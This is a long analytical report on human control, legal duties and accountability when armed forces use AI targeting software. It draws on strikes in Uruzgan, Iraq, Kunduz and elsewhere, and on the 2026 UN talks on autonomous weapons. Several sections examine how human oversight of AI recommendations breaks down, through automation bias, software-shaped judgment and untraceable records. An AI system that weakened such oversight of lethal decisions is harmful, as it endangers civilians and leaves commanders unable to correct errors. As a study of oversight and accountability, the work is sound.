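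Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022), in *A choking(?) engine of war*, describe an American strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010. A drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles for three hours while in contact with image analysts in Florida and a controller with special forces on the ground. At each stage the crew interpreted what it saw as a threat. It took the vehicles for a "convoy", adolescents for "military-aged males" and prayer for a sign of the Taliban. Two helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 civilians, including women and children. A US military inquiry found that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, partly because the drone crew had reported inaccurately.

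Many people took part in the Uruzgan strike, but their number did not protect the victims. A defender of distributed control would answer that the work was badly divided, and that no single person could have watched the video, known the ground force's situation and flown the helicopters. That is true, but it means that an organisation cannot claim control merely because it has many specialists. Someone has to hear the specialists' doubts as well as their conclusions, and have the power to stop the strike. Bode recommends that states specify what each person is there to achieve. That could be correcting the software's errors, stopping an attack in an emergency, deliberately slowing a decision down, or being accountable for it afterwards. Without such a purpose, an officer who is merely "in the loop" cannot tell whether he or she has done the job.

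### What people did in Iraq in 2003

Danielsson and Ljungkvist mainly study the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 to test the idea, common in academic writing on war, that individual people disappear inside bureaucratic and highly technical targeting. They relied on other people's studies of the campaign, so they can show that certain things happened but not how common they were. They distinguish four ways people affected targeting.

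The staff of the cell that matched aircraft with fixed targets had not planned to run it around the clock, but the pace of the war forced them to.

Others kept it running by departing from the rules. A senior legal adviser recalled that staff struck some targets at night to support troops in combat without waking the adviser to review them. Damage assessors fell so far behind that staff assumed targets were destroyed based on mission reports and the weapons used, and crews sometimes struck a target again unnecessarily.

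Friction arose where people had conflicting priorities or read the rules differently. The rules of engagement required positive identification, but for strikes in support of ground troops they did not specify whether the troops or the pilot had the final say, so each could reasonably have relied on the other to decide. Some aircrews saw returning with unused bombs as a failure, so they looked for extra missions or pressed controllers for "dump targets" such as abandoned vehicles.

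Finally, on about 40 missions, Australian pilots refused to bomb targets that American commanders had assigned to them, often because of the risk to civilians. One squadron leader said that each pilot had done so between once and half a dozen times.

The refusals qualify the second step of Ekelhof's argument. An operator who can see the target and is allowed to refuse can be the last effective check, and the 40 refusals changed what happened in a way that no approval board did. But the organisation behind the pilots made it easier for them to refuse. Australian forces re-examined every target the Americans proposed, and Australian commanders sometimes prompted the refusals. The dump targets show the risk of giving crews discretion, because those crews used it to get rid of bombs.

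### Control and agency

Ekelhof is mainly concerned with how people divide the work among themselves, though she allows that technologies share in it. Bode examines how software affects its users. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* she argues that people who work with AI share part of the thinking with it, so the decision emerges from their interaction. Studying the person and the program separately would miss this. She calls the result *distributed agency*.

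Suppose that software ranks possible launchers and analysts examine the top 20 each morning. After a few weeks, the analysts' idea of a typical launcher comes mostly from the software's choices. Their corrections then become training data for the next version, which ranks objects that look typical even higher. The analysts still make the decisions, but their sense of what deserves attention now depends partly on the software.

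Bode argues that giving machines the tasks they do best and leaving the rest to people creates new weaknesses, such as the difficulty of staying alert while a machine does most of the work. Military planners often assume that they can divide tasks this way. She places working arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency, and suggests that armed forces map their own. Arrangements that give the machine more agency may be less of a problem for processing data than for nominating targets.

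It helps to keep two things apart here. *Control* is the power to change the outcome. *Agency*, in a slightly narrower sense than Bode's, is a matter of who or what shapes the decision. The two often diverge:

| Person | Could this person change the outcome? | Did this person shape the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilot on a cloudy night | Yes, by not releasing the bombs | Hardly at all |
| Engineer who set the cut-off for launchers | No, not by the time of the strike | Yes, for every vehicle the software assessed |
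| Commander who approves the first target on a ranked list | Yes | Partly, together with the people and software that produced the ranking |
| Intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target | No, this officer could only warn colleagues | No, because nobody with authority acted on the warning |

A rule that a person must be able to veto every strike protects control, but it does little for agency if that person sees only what the software selected. By contrast, a screen that shows the age of the intelligence and the second most likely explanation makes the decision more the officer's own, without giving the officer any new powers.

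Bode's account is useful because software can influence what people notice and how long they think about it, even when humans keep every formal power. This point does not depend on her term "machine agency". One objection to the term is that it may make software sound answerable for deaths. She partly anticipates this by rejecting the notion of a machine agency separate from the people who built their choices into the software.

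### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control without assuming that it belongs to the operator. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, applied it to a whole system of people, devices and institutions, and set two conditions for such control.

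*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to imagine a change in the facts, such as a school bus stopping beside the launcher. The people responsible would then have a strong reason not to attack, and a system that tracks their reasons would hold fire, whether because a pilot saw the bus, an analyst called about it or a sensor detected it. If the system would attack anyway, it fails the test, however carefully people planned the mission.

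*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for those effects. An officer who approves targets from software without knowing what it checks does not meet this condition, and neither does an engineer who understands the software but does not know that anyone will use it to select targets.

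These conditions keep what is right in Ekelhof's argument, because the person who understands and the person who can stop the attack need not be the one who releases the weapon. They also restrict the wider loop, because good decisions before launch do not count as tracking if nothing can respond to what happens afterwards.

It remains unclear whose reasons matter. If Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target and the drone went there, its behaviour matched their intentions quite well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of relevant *moral* reasons, which excludes a wish to kill civilians, but people at war disagree about which reasons are moral. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since no system responds to every fact, and the two conditions do not specify how much is enough.

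### Three layers and three periods

Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch researcher, worked with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum on a more practical scheme, which they call the Framework for Comprehensive Human Oversight. It combines three layers of control:

- The *technical* layer contains the weapon and its software, including their sensors, limits and abort functions.
- The *socio-technical* layer concerns the people who work with them, and their training, screens and procedures.
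- The *governance* layer contains the institutions that set rules and demand explanations, such as ministries, senior commands, parliaments and courts.

Each of the three layers needs controls before, during and after use, which gives a grid of nine boxes. Weapon reviews belong under "before". The targeting cycle belongs under "during" because staff use it to plan and direct how a force uses its weapons in an operation. Accountability, which Verdiesen and her colleagues understand as the duty to explain one's conduct to a forum, depends heavily on the "after" boxes.

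The grid makes omissions easy to see. If a force has an abort switch and a well-trained operator but nobody who investigates civilian deaths, one box is empty. But a filled box can make a control look better than it is. A team for reducing civilian harm fills its box whether it has ten members or one. Tracking can be used to test each entry by considering whether the control would have made a difference if the facts had been different.

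### Minab and Kabul under both accounts

The two views of control imply different requirements for the planned strike at Minab and the short-notice strike in Kabul. The analysis of Minab assumes that the officials' unpublished account is correct.

The force that struck Minab had ample reason not to bomb a school, but it did not track the fact that the site had become one, because the analyst's 2019 note never reached the main database. Tracking would have required linking that database to the analyst's system or comparing the file with a recent image. Tracing probably failed too, because some staff believed that Maven would flag old intelligence. At least one person with authority over the target needed to know that nobody had checked the age of its description, and to have time to act.

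In Kabul the tracing condition is easier to meet. The members of the strike cell knew what the drone and the missile could do, and that they were deciding whether people would die. Tracking failed in a less obvious way than at Minab. The cell kept receiving new facts, but because of confirmation bias, these could hardly have led it to call off the attack. Better tracking would have required someone to argue for the innocent explanation over a voice link to the commander, and someone to look specifically for children in the last minutes.

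Verdiesen's layers give a longer list of requirements for both strikes:

| Layer | Minab, planned | Kabul, short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | *Before:* databases share changes to a site. *During:* software suspends an approval when a new image contradicts the file. *After:* logs show which data the staff used. | *Before:* support teams have a channel on which they can interrupt. *During:* the video is clear enough to show a child. *After:* the recording goes to reviewers. |
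| Socio-technical | *Before:* staff learn what Maven does not check. *During:* an analyst re-examines the site shortly before the strike. *After:* targeting staff correct similar files. | *Before:* the cell practises with harmless drivers as well as attackers. *During:* someone argues that the driver is innocent. *After:* people outside the cell assess the damage. |
| Governance | *Before:* commanders protect the civilian-harm team and set a maximum age for images. *During:* they reduce the number of strikes if checks fall behind. *After:* the government publishes its findings. | *Before:* commanders define how much evidence a strike in self-defence requires. *During:* a senior officer can order a pause. *After:* outsiders can examine the investigation. |

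The operators' ability to prevent the deaths differed sharply between these cases. The crew that launched the Tomahawks at Minab could not see the school, and better screens or training would not have revealed it. Only people elsewhere in the organisation could have saved the children. In Kabul, the people directing the drone had the last chance to intervene, with two minutes left and a child visible on the video. A rule that covered only the planning stage would have missed that chance.

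## What do law and policy require of each person in the chain?

The law of war covers the people who prepare a strike as well as the crew that carries it out. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty rule on precautions, places most of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers these duties customary law, which binds every state. The United States accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

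### Who has to check the target

Article 57 makes the people who plan or decide upon an attack responsible for precautions and for judging proportionality. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A staff officer who works down a list that software has ranked by military value alone could easily break this rule, because the list would not show that the next target would serve just as well and stands in an empty field.

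The Protocol doesn't specify ranks. Switzerland at first declared that these duties applied only to commanders of battalions or larger units, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. Under Britain's 2004 military manual, a person's duties depend on how much discretion they have. A commander-in-chief who chooses among targets has these duties, and so does a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A pilot who drops bombs on assigned coordinates has little discretion, so his duty is narrower, mainly to stop if something is clearly wrong.

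Many states, including Britain, understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A team with 20 minutes is therefore required to check less than a team with three months. But if a newer image is already on the server, even the team with 20 minutes should open it.

Nobody could carry out a strike if each person had to repeat everyone else's work. Article 57 contains no separate rule on relying on colleagues, but the word "feasible" leaves room for it. In practice the duties fall roughly as follows:

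| Person | Main duty | May normally rely on | Should stop relying on it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst or targeting officer | Verify what the target is | Reports and databases from other units | The record is old, or sources conflict |
| Weapons specialist | Find the weapon and method that endanger civilians least | The identification in the target file, and test data | Conditions differ from those in the tests |
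| Commander | Weigh the expected harm, and refuse if it is excessive | The staff's facts, estimates and legal advice | Somebody reports a doubt, or the file has an obvious gap |
| Operator | Stop if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive | The approval and the coordinates | The scene or the instruments contradict them |

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), an operator cannot use an order as a defence if it was manifestly unlawful, as an order to bomb a clearly marked hospital full of patients would be.

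The Belgrade embassy strike led to one of the few official opinions on relying on information from others. In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on whether to investigate NATO's campaign. It considered the aircrew not responsible for being given the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. It also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. A commander may therefore accept the staff's answer about one building, but must make sure the staff have the means to get it right. The opinion was not a court judgment, and some human rights lawyers thought it too lenient.

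The same problem arises when one ally relies on another's intelligence. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than planners had expected, and at least 70 civilians died. A Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American information. The Dutch could refuse a target, but that right is of little use to a country without the intelligence to judge the target.

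### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57 also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not specify who must do this. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. They might be the pilot, a controller or a duty officer at headquarters.

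The duty matters more as time passes, because the earlier checks become less reliable while the commander's approval looks the same on the screen. If one military site in 200 passed into civilian use each month (an invented figure), the chance that a correct file had become wrong would be 0.5 per cent after a month, about 6 per cent after a year and about 45 per cent after ten years.

Because the duty begins only when the problem "becomes apparent", it could seem to favour people who stop looking. The separate duty to verify limits this because it requires planners to do everything feasible, including any check of the target they can still make before the attack.

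A weapon that searches for targets without a radio link is a harder case. Once it is out of contact, stopping it is not practically possible, so on Britain's reading nobody has a duty to. The same is true of an artillery shell, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while the weapon may search for two hours. The better reading is that the problem moves to an earlier decision, the commander's choice of weapon. Choosing one that nobody can recall is a choice of means of attack, and the commander must justify it if a weapon with a link was available.

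### Three kinds of responsibility

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for everything its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, and must make reparation if they break the law. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons confirmed in 2022 that this applies to such weapons. The group added in its report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*, that the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must comply with humanitarian law.

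Individual criminal liability depends on what a person did and their state of mind. The ICC statute covers *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The Protocol uses the word "wilfully", which the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted to include recklessness, or seeing a serious risk and accepting it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough under either text. The UN mission that investigated Minab therefore made a significant claim when it found that the failure there "went beyond negligence". Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the ICC statute, so an ICC prosecution is unlikely.

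Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime, which a weapon cannot do, so a commander is not liable in this way when software picks the wrong vehicle. A commander who deliberately sends such a weapon against civilians is directly liable, as with any other weapon.

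### A death for which nobody is guilty

In an invented case, software flags a pickup truck carrying pipes as it drives past the tunnel where a missile launcher is hidden. The engineer has told the force that fewer than half the flagged vehicles are launchers, but knows nothing about this truck. An analyst studies the image for four minutes and sees what appears to be a launch tube, unaware that the training images contained hardly any trucks with pipes. The legal adviser reads a file that describes a launcher with no civilians nearby and finds no objection. The officer in charge sees that the analyst and the lawyer agree with the software's result, and approves the strike. The pilot bombs the coordinates through cloud, killing the driver, a plumber.

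Each of the five acted reasonably on the information available. A prosecutor would have to show that at least one of them meant to attack a civilian or, on the wider standard, saw a serious risk of doing so and went ahead anyway, and none of them did. Together they had enough information to doubt the identification, but criminal law does not pool what different people know to establish a guilty mind. The result would differ if the analyst had reported a strong doubt and the officer had still approved the strike.

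One reply is that the state is still responsible for the plumber's death even if no one committed a crime, and that commanders must still train their staff, set limits, investigate and correct mistakes. These duties grow with experience. A commander who leaves the cut-off and the procedure unchanged after a third truck full of pipes is misidentified can no longer claim to have been unaware of the problem.

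This reply is right, but Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so if everyone took them, the state may not have broken the law either. Even when it has, the plumber's family will seldom find a court that can hear their claim. Governments often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did when it gave China $4.5 million for the dead and injured at Belgrade. In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed requiring states to compensate victims of serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no one was at fault, but no treaty requires this.

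### How far engineers and companies can be liable

An engineer who sets a cut-off years before a war does not normally plan or decide upon an attack, so Article 57 does not apply. Helping someone commit a war crime is itself a crime only if the helper at least knows about it. The ICC statute generally also requires that the helper acted for the purpose of assisting the crime.

Courts have convicted suppliers who knew enough about how their goods would be used. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill prisoners. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for mustard gas. An engineer who writes code to pick out civilians for attack could face similar charges. Choosing a training set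 poorly is very different, because the engineer neither wants nor foresees a particular crime.

Civil claims face other barriers, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the government and the companies behind the ship's combat system. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992, holding that American law did not allow such claims over combat.

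Contracts and testing rules therefore matter more for engineers than the threat of a trial. A buyer can require a supplier to disclose error rates, keep records and repair known faults. The 1988 ruling gives suppliers a reason to disclose dangers, because a company that hides them may lose its protection.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The hospital belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had sent its coordinates to the American military days earlier. The crew believed they were attacking a building that the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence that November:

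- The aircraft took off more than an hour early for what seemed an emergency. The crew had no normal briefing and no data on protected sites.
- Its electronic link failed in flight, so the crew could not send video or exchange messages with headquarters by email.
- The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away, which made their sensors less accurate. When they entered the right coordinates, the system pointed them to an open field.
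- They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description from the ground and found the hospital.
- Back in their original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the description. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.
- About a minute before firing, they gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.
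- MSF reached an officer at Bagram air base at 2:20 a.m., about 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters understood the mistake at 2:37, when the gunship had already stopped.

There were at least three chances to stop the attack. The crew's own instruments gave a contradictory reading, headquarters had the coordinates, and the victims phoned an officer. The call alerted someone to the error, but the information took 17 minutes to reach anyone who could act on it.

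In April 2016 the military announced administrative or disciplinary measures against 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from removal from command to reprimands and retraining. No one faced criminal charges. The investigation had found that some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. None of those involved had known that the building was a hospital. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the violations did not make the attack a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts".

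MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, replied that a grave breach of the law does not have to be intentional, and that she could not understand why nobody had called off the attack. MSF asked for an independent investigation by the fact-finding commission under the First Additional Protocol, but the American and Afghan governments did not consent. Human Rights Watch argued that recklessness can be enough for criminal guilt.

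Votel had a reasonable case if the only question was whether someone had intentionally attacked a hospital. But American military law also punishes manslaughter through culpable negligence, negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, none of which requires an intention to kill. So even after the finding that there was no war crime, the armed force whose members had made the mistakes still had to decide whether to prosecute them.

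### Whether anyone can tell that AI was involved

The Kunduz investigators could reconstruct what happened almost minute by minute because recordings and witnesses survived. Software's contribution to a strike may be harder to trace. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that computer vision had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The American military has since reportedly said it could not determine whether it had used AI in particular strikes in Iraq in 2024. Outsiders know even less, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

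If a force cannot say whether its staff used AI, it cannot tell an analyst's own mistake from a software error that the analyst failed to catch. The first may call for training and the second for a different cut-off. A simple "AI used: yes or no" would not help much, because almost every target in a system like Maven passes through some kind of software. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need at least:

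- a reference number that connects the strike to the target file and the software's records;
- the version of each model and its settings, including the cut-off;
- the data the software used, with their dates;
- what the user saw on the screen, including any score or warning;
- what each person changed, approved or rejected, and how long it took;
- any independent source that somebody consulted.

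The force can keep such records secret and still show them to an inspector general or a court. It also needs to keep a record of the proposals that officers rejected. If they rejected 300 of 1,000, that suggests they were exercising judgment when they approved the rest. If they rejected only two, their approvals would call for a closer look.

### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have so far tried to write special rules only for autonomous weapons. On the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work, their expert group under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries took part. The elements are not a treaty. The table shows whom the elements, existing law and the ICRC's proposals each address.

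| Role | Existing law | Elements of September 2026 | What the ICRC wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Answers for its forces and must prosecute war crimes | Measures on responsibility and accountability, not yet binding | A binding treaty |
| Planner and commander | Verify the target, limit the harm, refuse excessive attacks | Control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law | Use only against objects that are military by nature, within limits of time and place |
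| Operator | Stop when an error becomes apparent | The same control and judgement | Effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time |
| Engineer and supplier | No direct duty under Article 57, though states must review weapons | Measures to reduce risk over the weapon's life | No unpredictable weapons, and none designed to target people |

The ICRC has held this position in outline since 2021, and the ICRC (2026) repeated two of its main demands before the September session. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks and missile launchers. That would exclude buildings and lorries that become lawful targets only because of how people use them, and it would rule out a weapon trained to find propane tanks at petrol stations.

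Much of the argument was about how to define an autonomous weapon. According to an unofficial, automatic transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch told a session that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the text means a group that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they set only a category and the weapon decides which objects within it to attack, the definition covers the weapon. On this reading, the definition would seem to exclude a munition sent against three launchers that analysts have found at one site, but it would cover a munition sent to find any launcher in the district.

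Negotiators disagreed just as much over the human role. The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, but it accepts that people cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. The negotiators settled on "control and human judgment". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

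Turkey stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. This position is close to the Dutch "wider loop". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, drew the opposite conclusion from the same principle of human responsibility. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, maintained that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

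Late changes weakened the text's requirements for engineers and testers most. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had written in August that predictability and reliability were essential to meaningful human control. The elements still require that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances, as in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting for the review conference. But if a weapon's records cannot be traced, a commander who understands the weapon in general may still be unable to explain a particular strike.

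A commentary listed by the Lieber Institute at West Point concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law, which already requires armed forces to verify targets and avoid excessive harm. The repetition is partly deliberate, because governments that wanted nothing new would not have joined a consensus on anything else. The shared definition is more useful, because without it states could agree to a ban and each decide that its own weapons were not covered.

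### The review conference in November

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with these elements. Human rights groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

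The UN talks ended without the binding rules that around 100 countries wanted fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters). A single objection can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" for the experts' work until 2028, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose "develop" instead.

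States disagree largely about whether existing law is enough. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, believes that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It said this at the September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Austria argued there that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Britain and China stressed consensus and did not call for a binding treaty.

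Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, as Anews reports. The General Assembly can vote by majority, so supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations there. They would probably get stronger rules sooner, but without the participation of some countries that build these weapons.

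### Britain reconsiders human involvement

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits before it is used. The policy therefore does not require a person to approve each attack.

The government is now reportedly rethinking the requirement. The Ministry of Defence's slides on the Digital Targeting Web made automation the default, which suggests a similar direction, although they concerned the network and not the weapons. A looser policy could save time against incoming missiles, which Britain's allies already let machines fire at under supervision. It would be much harder to justify for targets such as vehicles and people. Britain would still have to comply with Article 57 in either case.

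### Do any of these rules reach decision-support software?

The September elements do not cover software that only advises. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. Maven falls outside that description because it proposes a target and a person approves it. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, an opinion article on the American campaign against Iran, calls this a gap in the law. It argues that the important question is whether approving an algorithm's recommendation amounts to meaningful control.

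The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, so the classification of such software could change. If engineers connected it to armed drones and added a mode that let it order attacks by itself, the combined system might count as an autonomous weapon even while staff kept that mode switched off.

Other texts require little more. A US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI covers decision support as well as weapons but is not binding. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

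Article 57 already applies to people who plan or decide upon attacks, whatever tools they use. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, when there was time to open a newer image, has probably not done everything feasible to verify it, even if software recommended the target. But no rule specifies how much time, information and training such an officer must have, or requires the force to keep records that would show what the officer did.
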